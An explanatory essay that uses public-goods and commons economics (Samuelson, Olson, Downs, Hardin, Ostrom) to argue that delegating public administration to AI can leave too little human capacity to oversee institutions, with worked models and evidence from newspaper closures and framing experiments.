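# Society's Capacity to Steer Its Institutions as a Public Good or Commons, and Whether Delegation to AI Erodes It

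## What does it mean to call steering capacity a public good or a commons?

Steering capacity is a society's ability to oversee its institutions and change their course. Citizens use it when they vote out a government, sue a firm, go on strike, or spot a ministry's mistakes by reading an audit closely. Everyone benefits from it, including people who never do any of these things, so some writers call it a public good or a commons, two terms from economics. They also ask whether it is eroded by delegation, which means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle.

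In an imaginary town, twelve caseworkers at the benefits office decide claims for housing and disability support. The town buys an AI system that processes each file and issues a decision. For a year the caseworkers check every decision and find few mistakes, and the backlog disappears. They then check one decision in ten, and later only the appeals. The town does not replace caseworkers when they retire, and new staff learn to run the software and answer the phone. Eight years later, a woman loses a third of her housing support and asks why. The clerk reads her the explanation on the screen. It is fluent and cites a real regulation. It may well be correct, and the system may have been right all along, but nobody in the office can tell, because nobody there has ever decided such a claim from the file.

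Parts of this already exist. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which administers benefits, gained the power to automate decisions when Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) received assent on 4 June. The ministry's disclosure statement for the bill, also titled *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), defines an automated decision as one with no substantial human involvement. The ministry may now approve an electronic system to make any decision under the provisions that the law specifies. The Privacy Commissioner's office was still worried about the breadth of this power after consultation. Work and Income, the ministry's payments service, describes a modest use of it in *Modernising our processes*. The service limits automation to rules-based decisions that need no discretion, rules out generative AI, and promises that a person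 will carry out any review a client requests. That promise has value as long as the service employs people who can decide the claim without the system.

Other governments have larger plans. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that within two years it would run half of its government services on agentic AI (systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own). In the opinion piece *Beware of Government by AI*, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless.

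Even if the benefits office makes correct decisions, it may suffer what Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls "capacity dissolution", in which the decision or service remains but people's ability to explain, contest or repair it fades. Yao distinguishes this from ordinary deskilling, which can be harmless, as when someone gives up long division. Yao argues that even if an AI system executed every specified task flawlessly, someone would still have to judge whether the task was the right one and answer for it. The argument is conceptual, and Yao does not measure how often the loss occurs.

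### The four parts of steering capacity

Steering capacity has four parts: attention, understanding, leverage and organisation. The benefits office has lost some of each.

**Attention** is the human time available to examine what institutions and their AI systems do. Twelve people used to read files in the benefits office; now a few answer the phone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns research inside AI companies, distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight people actually carry out. An organisation may have the staff and expertise to check but not do so, out of negligence or to save money. In its second year, the benefits office had the capacity but left most of it unused. By the eighth year, that capacity was gone, but an outsider who saw only a steady stream of decisions could not have told the two years apart. The capacity needed also depends on how much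 oversight the work requires, so an office can fall behind without losing staff if the number of automated decisions grows.

AI systems can also direct people's attention when people still make the final decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks which claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, its staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff decide every case they open, but the model influences which cases they open.

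**Understanding** is the knowledge and unaided skill needed to tell whether an institution or an AI system is getting things wrong. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a software team whose automated checker does most of the detailed review. When the checker goes down, experienced staff are supposed to take over under company policy. But their job title and their good record while the checker was running don't show that they can still find the errors without it. Gan and Gan therefore tie the skill to a definite task, detecting a specified error without the tool. The benefits office could run such a test in an afternoon by giving a clerk fifty old files, some with known mistakes, and counting how many mistakes she finds with the software switched off.

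**Leverage** is the means to make an institution change. The woman with the reduced payment can appeal, the town council can cancel the software contract, and voters can replace the council. Legislatures have long kept this kind of leverage when delegating to central banks and regulators. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this arrangement works because legislatures can monitor those bodies, assess their performance and revoke the delegation. Monitoring and assessment require attention and understanding, while the ability to revoke is leverage. The council still has the legal right to cancel the contract, but if it did, it would immediately have nobody to decide claims.

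Leverage can still work where understanding is poor. Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to assess how much home care disabled people should receive, and Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that some people lost between 20 and 50 per cent of their care overnight. Nobody, including its creators, could fully explain the Arkansas system, yet courts eventually ordered both states to stop using their algorithms. By then some patients had suffered avoidable medical complications.

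**Organisation** is people's ability to agree on rules and act on them together. A claimant who gets a strange letter cannot see that four hundred others got the same one, but a claimants' association could compare the letters. A staff union could bargain for hours in which caseworkers decide files by hand, and the council could make that a standing rule. People have to find one another and agree to do these things, but they don't have to be cleverer than the software.

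Yao divides steering capacity differently, listing five capacities that people need when they delegate: setting ends, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising a practice, and participating in it. Giving reasons falls mostly under understanding, contesting and refusing fall mostly under leverage, and participating is close to organisation. Setting ends requires both understanding, to notice that a goal has drifted, and organisation, to agree on a better one. Yao does not list attention separately, though people need time to look before they can exercise any of the five.

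*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) comes closest to describing the benefits office. It treats AI in public administration as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) whose work it cannot fully observe. This creates three tensions: officials may be unable to assess the system's decisions, citizens may be unable to contest them, and the government may become too dependent on the system to take the task back. Dependency removes both understanding and leverage. The paper calls this pattern "failure by success" because the early efficiency gains are real and help hide the later loss of control.

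They also ran a survey experiment in which a final sample of 1,198 British respondents read short scenarios about tax, welfare and bail decisions, some with human officials in charge and some with AI. Compared with the human version, a scenario that mentioned only the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised the feeling of losing control by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. When the researchers added a paragraph about growing dependence on AI and shrinking human expertise, that feeling averaged 5.43, against 4.14 for the human version. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the answers record perceptions, so they don't show how much control people actually have.

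### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, nobody else can eat the grain of rice that Bob has eaten, but Sally's enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony does not reduce his. A good is excludable if its supplier can in practice withhold its benefits from people who have not paid. Bob can fence his land, but if he pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop Sally from walking home by its light. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of goods.

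| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: a streetlight |

Whether a good is "public" in this sense does not depend on who supplies it. A private donor can provide a public good, and governments supply many private goods.

Excludability and rivalry both come in degrees and change over time. Radio broadcasts were non-excludable until digital technology made it practical to shut out listeners who had not paid. As CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* explains, fish in the sea were effectively non-rival for most of history because there were far more than people could catch. Larger populations and better boats made them rival. A swimming pool also becomes rival when it gets crowded on a hot afternoon. So a classification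 of steering capacity that is correct today might not hold after technology changes.

A common-pool resource is the resource itself, such as fish or grass, while a commons is a shared resource together with whatever rules its users have for it. On English common land, particular people held legal rights to graze animals or gather wood, so the land was never open to everyone. CORE Econ reserves the term "common-pool resource" for cases like this, where a community shares access and can keep outsiders out, and calls a resource that anyone may use "open-access". The broader usage, associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, covers any rival resource from which it is hard to exclude users. This broader usage fits the table.

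### Free-riding, externalities, stocks and flows

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 to have a radio station, which costs 150. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally, who pays nothing, gains 100. If neither pays, there is no station and neither gains or loses anything.

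If Sally contributes, Bob gains 25 by contributing and 100 by keeping his money. If she doesn't, he loses 50 by contributing and nothing by keeping his money. He does better by not contributing in either case, and Sally faces the same payoffs. They therefore end up with no station, although both would have preferred to share the cost of one. This result assumes that Bob and Sally care only about their own payoffs and cannot make a binding agreement.

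An externality is an effect of a decision on others that the decision-maker does not take into account. A skipper who lands a catch of cod pays for fuel and crew, but not for the fish that other boats will fail to find as a result. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a honey producer's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. The benefits office may produce an externality by not replacing a caseworker. Its manager counts the salary she saves, but she has no reason to count the loss to the next town, which uses the same software and might one day have wanted to borrow someone able to check it.

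A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, and a flow is an amount that enters or leaves it over a period. The number of cod in the sea is a stock, while births, deaths and catches are flows. Gan and Gan treat the skill of checking as a stock. An organisation's future capacity equals what remains of its present capacity plus the practice and training that have newly taken effect. In the benefits office, the stock was what the caseworkers knew. Work on the daily files supplied most of the inflow, although nobody thought of it as training, and retirement and forgetting were the outflow. Some professions regulate the inflow directly. In the United States, for example, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in a type of aircraft in the past 90 days to serve on it.

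Because training takes time, an office must hold a larger stock of capacity than it currently needs. Suppose it needs a capacity of 1 at all times, loses 10 per cent of its stock each period, and must wait four periods before new training counts. The existing stock has to survive three rounds of loss, so Gan and Gan calculate that the office must start with 1.372 (1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1). An office that starts with exactly 1 falls short one period later, even if it starts retraining people on the first day.

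### The two claims

The worry about AI and steering comes from research on what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call "gradual disempowerment". They argue in *Position* that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state by replacing human work and thought piece by piece, without a sudden takeover. Each act of delegation might look as harmless as the one in the benefits office, but together they could cause a loss of influence that nobody chose.

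Two economic claims would explain how that could happen. The under-provision claim is that people maintain too little steering capacity because they cannot exclude anyone from its benefits, so each person does better leaving the checking, the lawsuits and the council meetings to someone else. Bob and Sally's radio station illustrates this problem, in which people contributed too little even before AI arrived. The depletion claim is that delegation reduces the capacity as overuse depletes a pasture, an image the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. On this view, society had a working stock of steering capacity, and each party that delegates leaves less of it for the rest.

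The claims put steering capacity in different cells of the table. Overuse can exhaust only a rival good, and a public good is by definition not rival. Sally does not wear out the streetlight by walking under it. If steering capacity as a whole were a pure public good, people might neglect it, but they could not exhaust it through overuse. However, its four parts need not all belong in the same cell. A caseworker who spends an hour on one file cannot spend that hour on another, but using her knowledge of the housing rules does not reduce it.

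## Is steering capacity a public good, and why would people under-provide it?

Steering capacity depends on the work of people such as caseworkers and lawyers, and it produces institutions whose mistakes people can catch and correct. Such institutions are a public good because their benefits are non-excludable and non-rival. The benefits are non-excludable because they reach people who did nothing to secure them. When courts ordered Arkansas to stop using its home-care algorithm, the change also freed disabled people who had never joined a lawsuit. The benefits are non-rival because one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. A family that moves to a town with an honest benefits office gains from that honesty without leaving less of it for the neighbours.

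Some inputs to steering capacity, such as a caseworker's hours, are rival, but the claim that people under-provide it depends only on non-excludability. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) defines a public good by that property alone and gives good government as one example of a common interest. People have a reason to free-ride on such a good whether or not use depletes it.

### How much oversight would be enough?

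Something is under-provided when there is less of it than the right amount. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard definition of that amount in 1954, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. He later described it as a mathematical exposition of a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had been developing for 75 years.

With a private good such as bread, each buyer stops when another loaf is worth no more to her than its price. A public good reaches everyone at once, so the right comparison adds up what one more unit is worth to all of them. Society should provide more until that sum equals the cost of the next unit:

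MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, meaning the most she would give up for one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, and another day of auditing costs 400 and is worth 0.05 to each of them. The day is worth 500 to the residents combined, so the town should buy it and keep buying days until the next one is worth only 400 to everyone combined. No resident would buy a day on her own, because she would pay 400 for a benefit worth 0.05 to her.

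Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, points out that the condition holds exactly only if the taxes that pay for the good do not distort people's behaviour. A tax that discourages work has a cost of its own, which can reduce the best amount of auditing.

### Why large groups fall short

Olson worked out when one member of a group would pay for a shared good alone. If the good is worth V to the whole group, the member gets a fraction F of that value, and the good costs C, she will pay only if F × V is greater than C. The day of auditing falls far short, since her share of the benefit is worth 0.05 and the cost is 400. Shares usually shrink as a group grows. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on what it is and how to get it, unless they are coerced or given "selective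 incentives". These are separate rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. As evidence, he noted that no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even though patriotism is a powerful motive and nearly everyone benefits from law and order.

Small groups are better at providing public goods, especially if one member has a large stake. That member may find the good worth providing alone, and the others then benefit without contributing.

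Anthony Downs had already applied similar reasoning to voters in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). A voter who studies a ministry's record gets a better government as a result only if her vote decides the election. If the better party would be worth 10,000 to her and her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million, choosing correctly is worth 0.01 to her, which is less than the value of the time it takes to read a page. If most other voters are well informed, she gets good government anyway, and if none are, she cannot produce it by herself. Downs concluded that most citizens would be irrational to seek out political information in order to vote. In his book of the same year, quoted in Cafe Hayek (2017), he added that elections therefore do not reflect "the true consent of the governed".

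Downs allowed for four exceptions: people who enjoy being informed, people who expect a very close election, people who want to sway other voters, and people who want to lobby the government. A trade association with a large stake in one regulation will study it closely, but persuaders, he noted, pass on only the facts that help their cause. Scrutiny is therefore scarce mainly where it would bring many people a small benefit each.

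Downs also noticed that people pick up some political information without trying, by chatting with friends, listening to the radio in the car or reading the newspaper at the barber's. A good deal of steering capacity may likewise be a side effect of things people do for other reasons.

### A hundred towns

Suppose 100 towns administer the same benefits system, and each can employ one skilled claims officer at a cost of 10. Her work is worth 12 to her town. Because she decides claims every day, she also joins a shared pool of people able to audit the common system, which is worth another 0.5 to every town, including her own. If all the towns keep an officer, each nets 12 − 10 + (100 × 0.5) = 52.

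Then an AI system becomes available that does the same work for 3. A town that switches saves 7 and loses only the 0.5 that its own officer added to the pool, so it gains 6.5 overall, whatever the other towns do.

| | The other 99 towns keep officers | The other 99 towns switch |
|---|---|---|
| **This town keeps its officer** | 52 | 2.5 |
| **This town switches** | 58.5 | 9 |

Every town switches, and each ends up with 12 − 3 = 9.

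Before the AI system arrived, free-riding did no harm. An officer was worth 2 more than she cost even if the town ignored the pool, so every town hired one, and the pool came into being without anyone voting or paying for it. This is by-product provision, in which work done for private reasons unintentionally supplies a shared benefit. The pool was worth 50 to each town, 25 times the gain of 2 that had led the town to hire. The AI system left that value unchanged, but keeping an officer now costs a town 7 more than the alternative. Under Samuelson's condition the towns should pay the 7, since each officer is worth 50 to all of them together, but under Olson's no town will, since she is worth only 0.5 to the town that pays. A town would keep her out of self-interest only if it received more than 14 per cent of the total benefit (7 ÷ 50), as a city with a fifth of all the claims might.

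After thirteen towns have switched, each of them nets 52.5, slightly more than when every town employed an officer, so they could truthfully recommend the software to their neighbours. The other 87 have dropped to 45.5 without changing anything, because the thirteen have stopped adding to the pool, although no town has taken anything out of it.

A hundred councils, unlike millions of voters, could meet and agree to keep their officers, but each would still gain 6.5 by quietly breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to hold one another to it. Downs thought people usually escape such a dilemma by all agreeing to let a central agency coerce them, as they do when they accept taxes.

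The example also exaggerates by making the hundredth officer as useful as the first. Suppose instead that the officers partly duplicate one another, so that the first is worth 50 to all the towns together, the second 25, the third 16.7, and so on. The seventh is then worth 7.1, just over her extra cost of 7, and the eighth only 6.3. The towns should keep seven officers and let the other 93 go. A levy of 0.49 on each town would cover the extra cost of the seven, who would be worth about 1.30 to each town. Left to themselves, the towns would still keep none. Under-provision therefore cannot simply mean having fewer skilled people than before, since a society might sensibly give up most of its claims officers and still make a serious mistake by giving up the last few.

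Olson used the word "by-product" slightly differently, to explain why some large groups have powerful lobbies. He found that their members had usually joined for another reason. The American Farm Bureau Federation grew from 163,000 members in 1933 to 1,275,000 in 1947 as its state branches set up insurance companies and other businesses that mostly served members only. It seems to have grown especially fast when polls and elections suggested that its policies were least popular. Farmers bought the insurance, and their dues supported the lobby. The bureau's leaders meant to lobby, whereas no town meant to create a pool of auditors, but in both cases the shared benefit depends on the market for something else. If a cheaper insurer had come along, the farmers might have lost their lobby without deciding to give it up.

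### What happened when newspapers closed

Local newspapers in the United States lost their advertising in this way. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness*, searched the archives of papers that later closed. Until about two years before closing, the average paper ran some 150 articles a year on local government and its budget, and about 750 that mentioned football. Classified advertisements helped pay for both. When the classifieds website Craigslist arrived in an area, it cut into that income, and the probability that a newspaper there would close rose by about ten percentage points. People who advertised on Craigslist instead of in the paper reduced the funding for scrutiny of local government without choosing to.

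The researchers used daily newspaper records from 1996 to 2015 to study 204 closures in counties that had at most three papers. They measured the effect on government through municipal bonds, which local governments sell to borrow from investors. Lenders should demand a higher interest rate from a badly run county because it is more likely to have trouble repaying. Starting three years after a closure, the rate on new bonds was 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher. The increase was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which are repaid from a particular project's income and are easier to misuse.

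A declining local economy could both ruin a newspaper and worry lenders, so Gao and colleagues tested for this in several ways. They compared each county that lost a paper with a neighbouring county of similar population that still had one, and found that borrowing rates rose by 7.3 basis points more where the paper had closed. Closures raised rates by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers but had no significant effect in counties with many, where other reporters could still cover the council. Closures linked to Craigslist's arrival raised rates by four to six basis points. After a closure, local government also employed about four more people per 1,000 residents, and its annual deficit grew by about $53 per resident. The effect on borrowing costs was about as large in states with high internet use as in states with low use, so online news had not replaced the papers.

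Gao and colleagues put the extra cost at about $650,000 for an average bond issue, assuming a rise of ten basis points on $65 million over ten years. At 5.5 basis points, it would be about $360,000. Local taxpayers bear this cost whether or not they bought the newspaper, and the newspaper had no way to charge them for the money it had been saving them. Its watchdog work was non-excludable and lasted only while readers and advertisers were paying for other things.

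Some of the effect may have little to do with worse government. After a closure, the prices at which investors traded a county's bonds varied about 5 per cent more, a sign that investors knew less about the borrower, and poorly informed lenders charge even honest borrowers more. The additional employees may be waste, as the researchers believe, or they may provide services that residents wanted. The 296 "closures" also include 152 newspapers that had cut back to fewer than four days a week and 59 that had merged with another newspaper, although the main results hardly change when the cutbacks are excluded.

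A later estimate from the advocacy group Rebuild Local News needs more caution. *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* applies an average premium of 8.6 basis points to borrowing in "news deserts" across the country. Gao and colleagues excluded counties that never had a daily paper during their study period, so their results may not hold in all news deserts.

### Contested, local and voluntary steering

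Cheaper borrowing is good for nearly everyone in a county, but most steering divides people. An audit that finds the benefits office has been overpaying pleases taxpayers but takes money from claimants. Olson acknowledged that a tariff is a public good for the industry that wants it, and that removing it is a public good for that industry's customers. He also noted that one country's military spending can be a "public bad" for another. He later argued that shared goods cause conflicts that private goods do not, because two people who like different bread can each buy their own, while everyone in a town lives under the same rules.

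One reply is that people can benefit from the capacity to correct an institution even when a particular correction hurts them. A claimant who loses money after this year's audit may be glad next year that someone in the office can spot an underpayment. This reply is persuasive for people who can expect to gain from some corrections and lose from others. It is much less persuasive for a group that loses every time, or when one faction controls the auditors.

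Samuelson's condition still applies to such cases, because a marginal benefit can be negative. If an audit is worth 3 to each of 60 people and leaves each of 40 others worse off by 2, its net benefit is 100, and it is worth having if it costs less than 100. But the 40 would pay to stop it. Bergstrom observes that in most public decisions, neither option is better for everyone. "Under-provided" still has a definite meaning in these cases, even though some people have good reason to want less of the good.

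Some steering capacity is also available only to people who pay for it. A union may represent only its members at an appeal, which makes its help a club good, and a firm's internal auditors work for the firm, which makes their work a private good. People do buy both. The same good can also be public for some people and not for others. In Olson's example, people whose windows overlook a parade see it for free, while others need a ticket for the stands. The claims officer's daily work benefits her own town, while her place in the pool benefits all hundred towns.

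Olson therefore argued that the body paying for a shared good should include exactly the people who benefit from it. A single town is too small to pay for the pool, since 49.5 of the 50 goes to other towns. A body can also be too large. Suppose an audit of disability claims would cost 100, shared equally by 100 residents, and be worth 15 to each of ten claimants. The benefit of 150 exceeds the cost, but the other 90 residents would lose 1 each, and they can vote it down.

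People also do much more for the common good than this theory suggests. Millions vote, and the American civil rights and environmental movements sustained large organisations for years. Olson explained voting by saying that it takes so little effort that many people disregard the effort. He cited Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of his day would vote to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not give twenty shillings to do it. Others say that people take satisfaction in doing their duty. Olson was wary of this answer, because if every sacrifice counts as self-interest, no evidence could refute the theory. He conceded that his account offered little insight into philanthropic and religious groups. In *Olson's Logic of Collective Action at fifty*, a review of later research, Pecorino (2015) was still discussing how far group size explains why politics serves some interests better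 than others.

A sense of duty does narrow the gap, probably most for acts that are easy or occasional. Casting a vote takes an hour, and a retired accountant may happily spend a winter reading the council's budget. But the claims officer learned to spot a wrong decision by deciding claims all day for years, and very few people will do that unpaid. Unless cheap AI auditing can replace her skill, volunteers are less able to supply understanding than any other part of steering capacity once the paid work that produced it is gone.

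## Can steering capacity be used up like a pasture?

The claim that delegation to AI depletes a society's steering capacity compares that capacity to a pasture, so the claim is only as strong as the resemblance between them. A pasture runs down when animals eat the grass faster than it grows. Steering capacity can decline because people are not replaced. If the paid work that trains claims officers disappears, nobody takes over from those who leave, and the society gradually loses people who can check its institutions.

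Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that other animals needed, but all the herders share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals. The other herders reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

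Suppose ten herders share the land, and one more cow earns its owner 100 but reduces the herds' combined value by 150. The owner bears 15 of the damage and comes out 85 ahead, while the other nine lose 135 between them. If all ten add a cow, each earns 100 and loses 150.

Hardin's main subject was population growth. He took the pasture example from lectures William Forster Lloyd gave at Oxford in 1833, as he recalled in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998). He also described the reverse case, pollution, in which people put something harmful into a commons. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves the whole cost of treating it and suffers only a share of the harm.

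Hardin argued that the harm an act does depends on the state of the system at the time, and this applies well to steering. A plainsman who killed a bison for its tongue 150 years before he wrote was not wasting anything important, but the same act would appal people once only a few thousand bison remained. Likewise, an office that lets its claims officers go does little harm if a hundred other offices still have theirs, but a great deal if no other office does.

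### Open access and governed commons

Hardin's pasture has no rules. He called it a commons, but his reasoning applies to open access, where nobody has a legal right to keep anyone else out. Ostrom (2000), in *Private and Common Property Rights*, credits Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop with clearly separating open access from common property in 1975.

*Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) points out that he also assumed herders would never talk to one another. In laboratory versions of the pasture, people who decide anonymously and independently do take too much. When experimenters let them talk face to face between rounds, they come close to the best possible harvest, even though standard game theory predicts that talking will make no difference.

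Hardin accepted the main correction. In 1998 he wrote that his "weightiest mistake" was leaving out the adjective "unmanaged". He now said that a managed commons might succeed or fail, but that ruin is inevitable where everyone may help themselves.

Confusing open access with common property did practical harm. From the 1960s, many developing countries nationalised forests, grazing land and fisheries that local people had been governing by their own rules. Those rules lost their legal standing. The governments gained formal control of the resources but lacked the money and staff to monitor them, so in practice anyone could use them. Ostrom cites studies of the damage to forests in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India.

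Delegation to AI often looks closer to open access than to a governed commons. The imaginary town could stop replacing its caseworkers without anyone's permission, and it had no obligation to other towns that might have wanted to borrow one. There are exceptions, such as the rule that keeps American airline pilots in practice. The correction to Hardin offers some hope, since people can make rules before a resource is gone, but it doesn't establish that they have done so for steering capacity. It also doesn't settle whether steering capacity includes anything people could overuse.

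### What would anyone withdraw?

In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) separates a resource system from the resource units that people withdraw from it. The system is a stock, such as a fishing ground, an irrigation canal or a bridge. The units are a flow, such as tonnes of fish, cubic metres of water or crossings. Many boats can work the same fishing ground, but only one can land any given fish. A renewable resource lasts as long as people withdraw units no faster, on average, than the system replaces them.

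People who share such a resource have to both maintain it and divide what it yields. When one farmer repairs a canal gate, every farmer on the canal benefits, so each is tempted to free-ride. Dividing the water is more like dividing a private good, because the water one farmer takes is no longer available to the others. Overuse arises only where people withdraw units in this way, so anyone who claims people are overusing steering capacity has to say what its units are.

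For attention, this is easy. The units are hours of a caseworker's, judge's or auditor's time.

Understanding has no obvious units. A claims officer who spots a wrong decision probably knows a little more afterwards, and explaining the mistake to a colleague adds to the office's knowledge.

Leverage can be used up in some ways but not others. A strike drains a union's strike fund, a lawsuit takes up a judge's time, and a union that strikes every month may lose public sympathy. But voting does not wear out the right to vote, and a successful lawsuit can make the next one easier by providing a ruling to cite. Organisation also tends to grow with use. For example, claimants who have compared their letters before know whom to contact when another strange one arrives.

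Even where units of steering capacity exist, delegation is an odd way to withdraw them. A town that dismisses its claims officer does not gain her skill the way a skipper gains a fish by catching it. The town also doesn't add anything harmful to the pool of skilled people, as Hardin's polluter does to the river. The nearest equivalent to a catch would be a software company hiring the officer away, because her working day can serve only one employer.

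### Two kinds of stock

The difference becomes clearer in a simple model of each stock. A standard equation for a renewable resource such as grass is:

next stock = S + rS(1 − S/K) − H

Here S is the present stock of grass, r is the stock's growth rate when it is small, K is the largest stock the land can carry, and H is the harvest. Growth is slow when there is little grass to spread and when the land is nearly full. Suppose the land can carry 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4. At 500 tonnes, the grass grows by 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes a year, so herds could eat that much each year indefinitely. If they eat 130 tonnes a year, the stock falls slowly at first, then quickly, and runs out in the eleventh year.

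A stock of skilled people follows a different equation:

next stock = (1 − d)S + E

Here d is the fraction lost each year to retirement, career changes and forgetting, and E is the number of newly skilled people. Gan and Gan's model of checking skill has the same basic form. If d is 10 per cent, a country with 1,000 skilled claims officers needs 100 new ones a year to maintain that number. If AI systems take over the work and nobody new learns it, about 349 skilled officers remain after ten years (1,000 × 0.9¹⁰).

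Suppose a pasture has also fallen to 349 tonnes. All the herders then take their animals away, and all the offices stop using AI to decide claims.

| Years after stopping | Tonnes of grass, no grazing | Skilled officers, no new entrants | Skilled officers, 100 new entrants a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 349 | 349 | 349 |
| 5 | 809 | 206 | 615 |
| 10 | 980 | 122 | 773 |

The grass recovers when the herders leave it alone, but the number of skilled officers keeps falling until someone recruits and trains replacements. Giving the remaining 349 their files back would keep them in practice and should slow the forgetting, but it would not bring back those who have retired. Even if 100 newly skilled people arrived every year from the first year on, it would take 25 years for the total to pass 950. These speeds depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and a different pasture might recover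 more slowly, but the more important difference is that the grass grows back without anyone paying for it.

The equations leave out two complications that bring the cases somewhat closer together. A fishery or forest that people exploit too hard may not recover even if they then leave it alone. And skilled people can replenish their own numbers by teaching. If each officer can train one newcomer every five years, 349 officers can train about 70 a year, but 20 officers can train only four, so a country that waits too long may have enough money for training but too few teachers. Ostrom makes a similar point about fishing grounds, where users learn how the resource behaves by working it for years and must pass that knowledge to the next generation.

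The second equation has no term for harvest, so nothing in it falls because people checked too many decisions. An office that checks more probably forgets less. Disuse is therefore the danger for most of steering capacity. The legal scholar Carol Rose used the term "comedy of the commons" for resources that become more valuable as more people use them. Her example, as Frischmann and colleagues relate, was a road system that supports trade, where the worry is that too few people will take part. A right of appeal is similar. If hardly anyone appeals, officials have little reason to keep records that would survive a challenge, and lawyers have little reason to learn the rules.

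Depletion by overuse therefore describes most of delegation's effects poorly. They are more like what happens when people stop contributing to a public good. Frischmann and colleagues draw the same distinction for ideas, which people cannot use up but may produce too few of. They also complain that "tragedy of the commons" has become a catchphrase for free-riding of any kind. A writer who uses the phrase that loosely about AI may be right about the danger but mislead readers about how it happens.

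### Giving and taking

A defender of the pasture image could reply that this is only a difference in description. When one of the hundred towns dismisses its officer, every other town ends up 0.5 worse off, whether we say the first town stopped giving it 0.5 or took 0.5 from it. Psychologists distinguish give-some dilemmas, in which people decide how much to contribute, from take-some dilemmas, in which they decide how much to withdraw, and the two can have identical payoffs.

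People may still behave differently in them. Andreoni (1994), in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, a working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the following year, tested a version of this with 80 economics students. They played ten rounds in groups of five, and the groups changed every round. In each round a player had 60 tokens. A token that she kept earned her one cent, and a token that she contributed earned half a cent for every member of the group, including her. Her earnings in cents were:

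x + ½g + ½G

Here x is the number of tokens she keeps, g is the number she contributes, and G is the total that the other four contribute. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 150 cents, and if everyone keeps everything, each earns 60. But a player always earns more by keeping a token than by contributing it.

The other four have 240 tokens between them. If X is the number they keep, then G = 240 − X, and her earnings can also be written as:

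x + ½g − ½X + 120

The two formulas give the same result for every possible set of choices. Andreoni used the first to write instructions for half the students, telling them that their contributions would help the others. He used the second to tell the other half that they would automatically earn 120 cents a round and that each token anyone kept would cost every other player half a cent.

Students who read about helping contributed 33.6 per cent of their tokens on average, while those who read about harming contributed 16.2 per cent. By the tenth round, these figures had fallen to 20.9 and 1.0 per cent. In an average round, 34.5 per cent of the first group contributed nothing, compared with 63.5 per cent of the second. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because all but one of the students correctly answered questions afterwards about which choices would earn them the most.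 Andreoni concluded that the "warm glow" of doing good must be stronger than the "cold prickle" of doing harm.

If this applied to steering, telling a council that its software "depletes a commons" might persuade it less than telling it that its claims officers benefit a hundred towns, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on. Of six earlier psychological studies that Andreoni lists, one agreed with his result, four found no significant effect, and one found slightly more cooperation in the take-some version. He did not consider them strictly comparable, partly because many gave people false information about what their partners had done. But they told people to "give some" or "take some", which is closer to the pasture than his own instructions were. *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, a later experiment, again found a difference overall, but the harmful framing mainly affected people with an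 individualistic outlook and had little effect on cooperative ones. Councils and companies deciding whether to buy software may not behave like either group of students.

The bookkeeping reply also leaves out time. Andreoni's players received 60 new tokens in each round, so their choices in one round didn't affect how many they had in the next. When a stock lasts from year to year, giving and taking differ in what happens if everyone does nothing. A pasture recovers if all the herders stay home, but towns that all do nothing lose steering capacity as their officers retire and aren't replaced.

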